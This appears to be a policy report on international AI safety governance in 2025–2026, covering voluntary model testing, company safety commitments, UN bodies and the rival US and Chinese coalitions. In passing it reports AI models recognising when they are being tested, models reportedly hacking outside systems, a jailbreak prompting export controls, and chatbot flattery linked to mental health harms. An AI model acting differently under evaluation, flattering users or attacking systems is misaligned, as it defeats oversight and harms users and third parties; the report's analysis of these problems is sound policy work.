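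The White House finished the detailed framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but officials did not publish it (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The National Security Agency has a central role in the programme and wants access to all models. Its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

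Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the programme a "de facto" licensing system. That may be an exaggeration, since companies can legally ignore the programme, though those hoping for federal contracts might find it hard to refuse the NSA. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans, and says the framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight.

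The order's value to other countries is less certain. Conner points out that by mid-October it was still unclear whether the framework prevented developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it did, the British institute could lose early access to American models. Other governments would then have to rely on classified American tests that they could not examine or repeat. The programme also concentrates on hacking, so a model could pass and still be dangerous in other ways, although the older access agreements cover some of those dangers.

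### What the new names changed

Between February and December 2025, the British and American institutes and their network all dropped "safety" from their names. In Britain, the change narrowed the range of subjects the institute covered more than it weakened its testing. Ministers said the renamed AI Security Institute would not focus on bias or free speech, and they gave it a new team to work on criminal misuse. It continued to study severe risks, including loss of human control.

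The American change went further, because when the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, the Commerce Department also asked it to assess foreign AI systems and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That September, the center judged that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. Its measurements may well be right, but Chinese developers have reason to distrust an evaluator that is also supposed to promote their competitors.

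CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the network's members confirmed a change of mandate as well as name at a meeting in San Diego. Britain became the coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The practical difference seems small, because all three joint exercises had concentrated on testing methods before the name changed. The focus on measurement probably makes it easier for the United States to stay in the network, but members now have less reason to discuss what developers should do about a bad result.

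### The Seoul commitments and how companies kept them

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework would explain how the company assessed severe risks and which risks it would consider intolerable without better safeguards. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep below their own thresholds. As written, this last promise is more demanding than any that governments made at the summits.

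By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. The three Chinese signatories (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI) had not. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies generally did not set numerical limits on the risk they would tolerate or say which AI capabilities would make them pause development. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on each criterion would score 52%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

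The criteria behind these scores require more than the Seoul text does, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The scores also measure what companies wrote, and a company with a good framework might not follow it. Still, the lack of clear thresholds for pausing is a serious gap, because without them nobody can tell when the promise to stop applies.

### The White House accord and the Dumfries House Principles

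Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Four of the six did not sign the international Paris declaration six weeks later, so the accord covers important developers that the declaration does not.

According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, including for biological, chemical and hacking risks. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. An external auditor or evaluator then makes an independent assessment. Finally, a committee of independent board members receives all the reports and oversees the fixes.

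Outside auditing would be an improvement for a company that doesn't already have it. But the auditor reports to the company's board, which may have commercial reasons to keep bad news private. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves.

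The people involved disagree about what should follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", whereas Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also described it as a start. The accord's text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

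Companies' record on an earlier White House pledge gives some idea of what to expect. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made in 2023. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights (the files needed to copy a model) was only 17%. The scores rest on public information, so a company that protected its weights well without disclosing it would score badly. This may partly explain the 17% average, but it also means that outsiders can't tell whether companies are keeping their promise to protect weights.

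The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 are less demanding. King Charles III invited AI leaders to a meeting in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then ran confidential talks on a common text. According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), the ten principles say that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that people must always control it. They also call AI an essential engine of human progress and cover work, education and the environment.

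It isn't clear that companies have formally signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites a BBC report that lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names most of the same companies only as participants, and it says the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. Employees may find the principles useful for challenging a decision inside their company, but a government could hardly use them to show that a company had done something wrong.

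### The Hiroshima reports

The G7's Hiroshima Process asks companies to describe what they actually do. G7 governments began it under Japan's presidency in 2023 and agreed on a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework based on the code. Companies answer a questionnaire in seven parts:

- identifying and evaluating risks;
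- managing risks and protecting information;
- reporting publicly on advanced systems;
- governance and handling of incidents;
- labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin;
- research on safety and social risks;
- contributions to human and global interests.

A company might explain, for instance, when it uses outside testers and how its managers respond to an incident. The OECD publishes these explanations but does not audit them.

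Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies, such as Fujitsu, NTT and SoftBank. Meta and xAI did not take part. The framework is open to companies outside the G7, but none of the leading Chinese developers reported.

The OECD's review of these reports, *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?* (2025), found that many organisations combined technical tests with adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system fail. Some also used AI to test AI. Some organisations were more open than others, and tools for tracing AI-generated content were uncommon outside the largest technology companies. Organisations said they took part to build trust and to learn from one another.

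When companies answer the same questions, a customer or regulator can compare them, which is hard to do with 12 differently structured frameworks. But companies choose how much to say, so two developers could both report that they test for dangerous abilities when one spends two days on it and the other two months. Small companies may also struggle to answer questions written with large developers in mind.

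The second version of the scheme, still in preparation in early 2026, would be most useful if it collected facts that someone could later check, such as how many days outside testers had with a model or when a company reported an incident. But more precise questions might discourage some companies from answering, so the G7 faces a small version of the trade-off between breadth and depth.

### The International AI Safety Report

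Governments can't judge companies' reports without some agreement about the risks. The International AI Safety Report, which reviews the scientific evidence, is meant to provide a basis for that agreement. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, and more than 100 experts contributed to or advised on each. About 30 governments, including those of the United States and China, nominated members of the first edition's advisory panel.

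The Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for governments with different policies to support. It does describe an "evidence dilemma" that they face. Governments that act before the evidence is clear may impose useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for proof, a danger may arrive before they have prepared for it. Voluntary testing is attractive partly because it can produce evidence without committing a government to a rule.

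The 2026 edition also reports that some models have become better at recognising when they are being tested, and that results before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave afterwards. A good result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. This is a problem for mandatory tests too, but it is worse in a voluntary scheme if institutes have only limited access and a few weeks to work.

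The Safety Report's effect on policy is hard to measure. Governments read similar evidence in 2023 and 2026 and still reached different conclusions about regulation. The report does at least give institutes and diplomats common terms and an agreed list of dangers. The UN's newer scientific panel may extend these to governments that had little part in the summits.

### When companies keep voluntary promises

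A simple calculation helps to show when a voluntary promise is likely to hold. Ignoring its managers' own concern for safety, a company has a reason to keep a promise as long as

C < p × L,

where C is the cost of keeping it, p is the chance that others will discover a breach, and L is what the company would then lose in customers, contracts, lawsuits or stricter laws.

Suppose, for illustration, that a test would delay a model at a cost of $100 million and outsiders have a 20% chance of noticing if the company skips it. The company has a financial reason to run the test only if getting caught would cost more than $500 million. If a rival is about to release a similar model, the same delay might cost $300 million, and the penalty would have to exceed $1.5 billion. A company that usually keeps its promise to test may therefore break it when competition is close. Public reporting can offset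 this. If it raised the chance of discovery to 60%, a penalty above $500 million would again be enough.

Reputational pressure works best when a breach is easy to see. When Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025, anyone could see that the usual safety documentation was missing. Google published a first version about three weeks later, and in August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

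Rushed testing is much harder for outsiders to detect. On the day companies signed the White House accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball adds that executives had asked for faster testing, according to company emails the newspaper had seen. If the report is right, it is strong evidence that commercial pressure can override a company's internal checks, and it suggests that the accord's internal teams will need the authority to delay a release.

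Governments can raise the penalty for refusing outside tests by buying AI only from companies that accept them. This could work with developers that want large public contracts, and it needs no new law if agencies already control their contract terms. It would have little effect on a company that sells mainly to consumers or gives its models away. Governments might also be reluctant to exclude the best model when a rival state's agencies are free to use it.

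The threat of law is probably the strongest support for voluntary schemes. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for similar ones. Companies that had written a framework after Seoul therefore had a head start. The threat is weaker at the federal level because, according to Duball, Trump opposes legislation and Congress is at an impasse. Lawsuits may partly make up for the weaker federal pressure. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

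Critics such as Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, want legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that drives unsafe decisions. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagrees that there is a conflict, saying "Safety is how trust is earned." Huang is right about faults that customers would notice and a company can fix in a day. His argument is much weaker for a rare catastrophe, because customers can't see how likely it is, and a company that skips precautions may look trustworthy until it happens.

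Some companies openly make their safeguards depend on their rivals' behaviour. Under its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This is reasonable in an assurance game, where restraint benefits a developer only if others show it too. But it means that one careless developer outside a voluntary scheme can weaken the promises of those inside it, and no Chinese developer signed the White House accord.

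## Development and access as the price of agreement at the United Nations

Most governments have no frontier developers to regulate. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to Tanner and colleagues. Governments elsewhere therefore tend to think of innovation as access to AI, meaning affordable computing power, trained people and systems that suit local needs.

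Governments whose companies lead in AI worry that safety rules will make them lose that lead. Other governments worry that rules meant to address dangers created by foreign companies will make AI more expensive or unavailable to them. These other governments are the large majority at the UN, and their support for a safety baseline may depend on what they get in return.

### What developing countries ask for

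Many leaders argued for wider access to AI during the General Assembly in September 2026. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects their statements. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, skills training and affordable access. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, backed a capacity-building fund and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt, of which the country is the world's largest producer.

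Smaller states also want a say in the rules. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said AI needs rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". In 2024 the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* found that seven countries belonged to every non-UN AI governance initiative in its sample, while 118 belonged to none.

Developing countries disagree about safety itself. Türkiye's president wants a UN convention on AI, while Argentina's president promised not to regulate pre-emptively. Nigeria's vice president said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Pakistan's foreign minister took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, but told the Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

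Pakistan's concern is reasonable. If governments capped the computing power anyone could use for training, companies with frontier models could keep selling them while newcomers struggled to catch up. Requiring companies to test models before release would exclude far fewer newcomers, provided they could afford the tests.

### How issue linkage works

Issue linkage means combining two subjects in one negotiation, so that a country that gains little from one can gain from the other. Suppose a safety rule would impose a loss of c on a country and bring it a safety benefit of s, while other countries would gain g if it joined. If c is greater than s, the country will refuse the rule if it is offered alone. The others can still persuade it by offering help worth more than c − s, and they still benefit overall as long as they give up less than g to provide it.

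Suppose a rule lets public bodies buy only AI models that outsiders have tested. If a country loses 5 units of benefit because it loses access to cheap untested models, and gains only 2 from greater safety, it needs at least 3 units of help to agree. A deal is possible only if other countries gain at least that much from the rule.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a successful example. It phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries used little of these chemicals at the time but expected to need them as more people bought refrigerators. The protocol gave these countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out. In 1990 its members agreed that industrialised countries would pay into a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The protocol also restricts trade in the chemicals with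 non-members, which gave countries another reason to join.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits other members to sharing it. Nearly every country has joined, although many also had security reasons to do so. Sharing technology can also be dangerous. India, which never joined, conducted a nuclear test in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

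In both treaties, the countries receiving help were the ones whose restraint others wanted. This is much less true of AI, because a safety baseline mainly has to restrain American and Chinese developers. Bangladesh, for example, has no frontier model to delay. So g in the formula may be small, which would give rich countries little reason to pay much.

Developing countries could offer to buy only tested models, report incidents, and refuse to host data centres for developers trying to avoid another country's rules. One small country's purchases would hardly influence a developer, but a common policy across Africa or South Asia might.

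Poorer countries may also accept a baseline more readily if it requires less of them. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission to the UN from a civil society coalition, calls for "common but differentiated responsibilities". This principle comes from environmental negotiations, where it means all countries share a duty but richer ones do more. Applied to frontier AI safety, it could require full testing in countries that build the most capable models and only incident reporting elsewhere.

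### The Global Dialogue and the scientific panel

In August 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, creating two bodies for AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives them evidence.

| | Global Dialogue | Scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
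| Who takes part | All 193 UN members and accredited organisations | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
| What it produces | A summary by two co-chairs | An annual report and shorter briefs on single topics |
| Term | A session in July 2026 and another in May 2027 | Three years |
| Main limit | Does not negotiate | Made no policy recommendations in its first report |

Development was part of the Dialogue's purpose from the start. The mandate, as quoted in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, includes helping AI contribute to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and closing digital divides. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI is one of the resolution's seven themes, alongside others such as capacity-building, human rights and open-source software.

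The United Nations says the Dialogue ends with a summary instead of a negotiated text so that every country can take part on an equal footing. This format makes it easier for small delegations to speak freely. It also means that no government can use the Dialogue to trade a safety commitment for aid, because such a trade requires negotiation.

The UN describes the Dialogue as an annual event, but its mandate covers only one more session, according to participants in a policy discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise. American support is also doubtful. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the United States voiced opposition at a Security Council debate the day before the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, only a month after the consensus vote.

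### The first session in Geneva

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN counts more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. Organisers grouped the seven themes into four discussions, on opportunities, access, safety and human rights.

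The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, whose remarks emphasised adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, exaggerate when they refer to the country's "absence", but it did take part only at working level.

The EU's call for an independent scientific baseline was closer to the safety theme. Like Australia and Uruguay, the EU also based AI governance on international human rights law in its statement. The statement by the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main grouping of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The article concludes that a human rights approach divides governments, and that the one recurring theme that could produce commitments is access to AI, together with the ability to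 set conditions on it.

China's ambassador, Jia Guide, wanted the UN to focus on capacity-building. He also defended countries' right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", as Xinhua reported in *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). A country that depends on foreign suppliers has good reason to want such a right, and Chinese companies would benefit if more countries used it to resist American pressure.

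Secretary-General António Guterres announced a network for cooperation on capacity-building and pressed for a Global Fund for AI. A UNESCO official told the session that 66 UN entities already run 623 capacity-building initiatives, but only 87 of these involve more than one entity, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Tools and research are more common than training among the initiatives.

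The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, later named four areas of emerging convergence:

- AI's promise for development, as long as countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access;
- the need for investment and cooperation to close gaps in computing power, data and skills;
- respect for human rights, especially the protection of children;
- the need for international cooperation, with the UN as a place to meet.

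Safety was one of the session's four discussions, yet this list mentions neither testing nor loss of control. The safety discussion also covered compatible rules, and only that part appears in the list, under the fourth area. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the fourth area in full. The co-chairs may have thought compatible rules were the only part governments could agree on. They present the list as their own observations, so it doesn't commit anyone.

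### What the consultation measured

Before the session, the UN received 1,532 written submissions from governments, companies, researchers, civil society and others. According to the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high.

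The consultation method makes it hard to tell from this result whether governments care less about safety than other groups do. The consultation form, which the OECD (2026) completed, let respondents select up to four of the seven themes but did not ask them to rank their choices. The ranking is therefore probably based on how many respondents in each group selected each theme.

A count like this can hide a lot of agreement. Suppose 100 governments replied, with 80 selecting capacity-building and 78 selecting safety. Capacity-building would rank first, even though at least 58 governments had selected both. The ITU's announcement gives no totals, so the real gap could be this small or much larger.

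The question's wording may also have influenced the answers, because it asked for themes that reflected respondents' priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity". A government with no frontier developers and few AI specialists can do more to train its officials than to test frontier models. It might therefore select capacity-building and still want someone else to do the testing.

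The split also isn't simply between rich and poor countries. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the largest share. If most groups put safety first, many people in developing countries probably chose it too. But respondents volunteered, so the consultation doesn't show what the wider public in any country thinks.

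It would be wrong to read the result as a vote against safety rules.

### The panel's preliminary report

The scientific panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, a week before the session. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, the panel found that reliable methods of controlling AI agents lag behind the agents' growing abilities. The panel also documented links between chatbots' tendency to flatter users and severe mental health harms, and described the same evidence dilemma as the International AI Safety Report.

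The panel found that countries fall behind because they lack both the technology and the capacity to influence how AI develops. That capacity includes infrastructure, skilled people and competent public institutions, so free access to a foreign chatbot would leave much of the gap in place.

The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise its evidence. This probably helps the panel keep the trust of governments that disagree about regulation. Less than three months later, however, Bengio called at the Security Council for frontier AI to be licensed, which makes it harder to keep the panel's evidence separate from policy advice. A government that opposes licensing could use his statement to question the panel's neutrality, even though members serve in a personal capacity.

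The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates through an open call and independent review, and it says they are independent of any government, company or institution. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three other researchers were unconvinced in their July Tech Policy Press article, *The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence*. Aneja and Gupta instead criticize the report for discussing harms such as the concentration of power without clearly identifying the companies and governments responsible. A panel that avoids blaming anyone may be easier for governments to accept, but its evidence is less useful for deciding whom to regulate.

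### Whether development displaces safety

There is some evidence that development goals displace safety. The New Delhi declaration promoted wider access and left out the word "safety", and the Geneva co-chairs' list has a similar gap. Aneja and Gupta object that the UN treats wider access to AI as good in itself, without asking who profits or whether AI works in development projects. A hospital given a faulty diagnostic system may be worse off than one given nothing.

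But the two aims overlap more than these texts suggest. Models' safeguards vary by language, so people in Kenya have their own reasons to want safety tests in Swahili. Specialists who can run those tests also add to a country's AI capacity. Help with testing and training would make a safety rule cheaper for a developing country to apply and more useful to it, so it would need less compensation for joining.

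The Call for Control, which paired mandatory testing with wider access to expertise, is the closest thing to such a bargain so far. It is weak evidence that linking the two works, because the signatories gave up very little and nobody promised money.

Competition between the United States and China makes it harder for the UN to get governments to accept safety duties in return for help. In the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), American officials offer allies advanced AI while rejecting global governance. China presents its new World AI Cooperation Organization as a way to help countries build their own capabilities. A government that can get computing power from either country without accepting safety duties has little reason to accept them for UN help.

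Development has therefore displaced safety in some UN and summit texts, but it has not yet prevented a binding safety rule, because governments in Geneva were not negotiating one. A Global Fund for AI could give poorer states a reason to accept baseline safety rules if it paid for testing laboratories and computing power in countries that applied them. Donors would be hard to find, since the two countries with most of the computing power can gain more influence by giving access directly.

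## Coalitions led by the United States and by China

American and Chinese officials can offer other governments the computing power, models and training that a UN fund would struggle to provide. Either country could make safety testing a condition of its help, but so far neither has. In return for their help, the Americans mainly want cooperation on supply chains and export controls, and the Chinese ask for very little.

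### How a club works

In economics, a club gives its members a benefit that outsiders can't get, and members accept the club's terms to keep it. If outsiders could get the same benefit anyway, a government would have no reason to accept a costly rule in order to join. A country does better inside the club as long as

b − c > a,

where b is the value of membership, c is the cost of obeying the club's rules, and a is the value of the country's best alternative.

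Suppose American chips and models are worth 10 to a country, and Chinese ones are worth 8. A rule limiting the country to models that outsiders have tested would leave it 4 worse off. These numbers are invented. Each cell gives the value of the American offer first.

| | Chinese offer without the rule | Chinese offer with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **American offer without the rule** | 10, 8 | 10, 4 |
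| **American offer with the rule** | 6, 8 | 6, 4 |

If only the American offer includes the testing rule, the country chooses the Chinese one. If both include it, the country chooses the American offer and uses tested models. But Chinese officials could then win the country over by dropping the rule, because 8 is more than 6. They would have a reason to keep the rule only if they valued safety more than an extra partner, or expected the Americans to respond by dropping it too.

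The example also assumes that a country has to choose. Many governments accept help from both sides, which makes the threat of exclusion weaker.

### American exports and Pax Silica

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* compares it with a Chinese plan from the same month. The American plan calls for "full-stack" export packages, in which the government helps companies sell several AI technologies together. Countries would get priority if they joined "America's AI alliance" and aligned their export controls with those of the United States.

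That month President Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, through which groups of companies propose such packages. A package includes chips, data systems, models, cybersecurity measures and applications.

On paper, this is a real club that offers a valuable benefit on one condition. The condition concerns who else may buy the technology, not whether the models are safe. The plan covers safety without using the phrase "AI safety". It includes a section on testing and has government bodies evaluate models for cyber, biological and nuclear risks.

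Pax Silica applies similar ideas to a group of countries. It began in December 2025 with seven members: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. They include the EU, which hopes for better coordination with allies and new opportunities for European business, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

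In *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), members say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, including frontier models. They also agree that it is important to cooperate to protect sensitive technologies and to reduce "excessive dependencies". Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) explains that the aim is to reduce dependence on China, though the declaration names no country. On safety, members call trustworthy systems "essential" but do not define them or promise any testing.

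The declaration is non-binding, and its benefits are still modest. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* finds few tangible outcomes so far, among them a training initiative with Stanford University and Pax Pass, a pilot scheme in Panama to speed up shipments of chips and minerals from approved partners. Tanner and colleagues report that the State Department expected to fund three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each. They also report that several participants in their policy discussion questioned what Pax Silica had to offer.

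In February 2026 the Abu Dhabi company G42 announced an assurance framework for meeting Pax Silica's compliance demands, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). If a company will submit to outside checks to get American technology, it would probably accept safety tests for the same reason.

### The AI Opportunity statement

At the second Pax Silica summit, in Washington in June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate text on AI policy, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The statement, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, sets out three priorities.

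The first priority is "pro-innovation regulation". Signatories aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies and citizens can "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems". "Test" here means trying out new products rather than checking them for danger. The second priority is cooperation on energy, minerals and chips, including opportunities to "jointly export our AI stack". The third is private investment, with wider access to computing power and support for both open and closed models.

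The statement uses the word "trusted" six times and never uses "safety" or "risk". A supplier can be trusted in this sense because it comes from a friendly country, even if nobody has checked its models for dangerous abilities.

MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. This slightly overstates the text, which never mentions strict regulation and mostly uses verbs such as "aim", "seek" and "explore". A government could sign it and still require safety tests, arguing that the tests help companies win customers' trust. The statement is therefore better evidence of what American officials wanted partners to say than of what those partners will do.

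### The hold on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, thirteen days before the summit, the US government showed partners that it could cut off their access to American AI. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing national security concerns about a reported jailbreak. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide to comply, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. The restriction covered "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside", quoted in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), so citizens of allied countries lost access too.

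Jacob Helberg of the State Department said the American government was managing releases carefully so that friends and partners would not "get attacked or compromised in unintended ways". This was a reasonable defence, since partners were also at risk if criminals could get around a model's safeguards.

But the hold made the American offer less reliable. If access worth 10 to a country has a 30% chance of disappearing when it is needed, the country should value that access at about 7, less than the 8 it would get from the Chinese alternative in the earlier example. Users of an open-weight Chinese model can keep a copy whatever Beijing later decides. Tanner and colleagues report that many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models, and that several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were harder to get or too expensive.

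A shared safety test might have reduced this damage. If partners had known in advance which results would delay a model and who would check the repairs, they could have planned for the interruption and might have believed that it was about safety. In this respect, a shared test would make the American club more attractive, even though it would occasionally delay a product.

### The Chinese plan and a new organisation

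China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, issued at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, promotes open-source AI and help for developing countries. On safety, it calls for timely risk assessments and for managing AI in tiers. Just Security finds it vaguer than the American plan, which names specific risks and the agencies responsible for them. Both plans rank safety below economic growth. Just Security argues that this is because neither government wants strong measures that its competitors might ignore.

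The main institution produced by this policy is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The founders included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. António Guterres attended, and said the next day that AI cannot be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

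Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November there were 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts ten African countries among WAICO's first 29 signatories, and three more signed in July. No Western country has joined. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were therefore probably wrong to think that WAICO had few African members. They also called it more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments.

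Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the agreement article by article. The agreement's four purposes are to make AI available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap in access, and address AI's risks while promoting safe and ethical systems. WAICO's functions include matching countries that need technology with countries that can supply it, building skills, supporting open-source AI, and coordinating technical standards and governance rules. The agreement covers only civilian AI.

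The agreement doesn't require anyone to test a model, report an incident or delay a release. Chinese officials present the lack of constraints as an advantage. A Chinese-language Xinhua report of 19 July 2026 says joining won't affect countries' cooperation with others or put "unnecessary" limits on their AI development.

WAICO is barely a club in the economic sense, because the most useful thing China has given other countries is open-weight models, which they can use without joining. In return for an annual contribution, members get a vote, training and perhaps easier access to Chinese partners. The table compares these terms with the American ones.

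| Arrangement | What it offers | What it asks | Safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI exports | Packages of chips, models and applications, with government support | Aligned export controls, for priority | None for buyers; packages include cybersecurity |
| Pax Silica | Access to AI technology for "trusted partners" | Cooperation on supply chains, investment and sensitive technologies | None; trustworthy systems are "essential" |
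| AI Opportunity statement | Joint research, investment and computing power | Support for pro-innovation regulation | None; AI should be "secure and trusted" |
| WAICO | Training, contacts with suppliers and a vote | An annual contribution | None; safe and ethical AI is a stated aim |

WAICO could still adopt safety rules later. Its council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend. If all 38 signatories ratified, 26 would have to attend, and 18 of them could pass a decision. (For the original 29 members, the minimum would be 14 votes, not the 13 that Magliveras gives.) China would have no formal veto, although the host country of a new organisation usually has a lot of influence. Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually produce binding principles without a new treaty.

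The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to the text of its decision. Tatar-inform, a Russian news agency, reported on 18 November that Russia's government had also accepted it. A body that starts with so few members could pass rules easily, but those rules would have little influence on countries outside it.

### How Kazakhstan hedges

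Kazakhstan has joined both groups. In late June 2026 its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the AI Opportunity statement in Washington, according to Казахстанская правда's *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026). Kazakhstan was also the first country in its region to join Pax Silica. Three weeks after the Washington statement, Madiyev signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. In September Kazakhstan backed the Call for Control.

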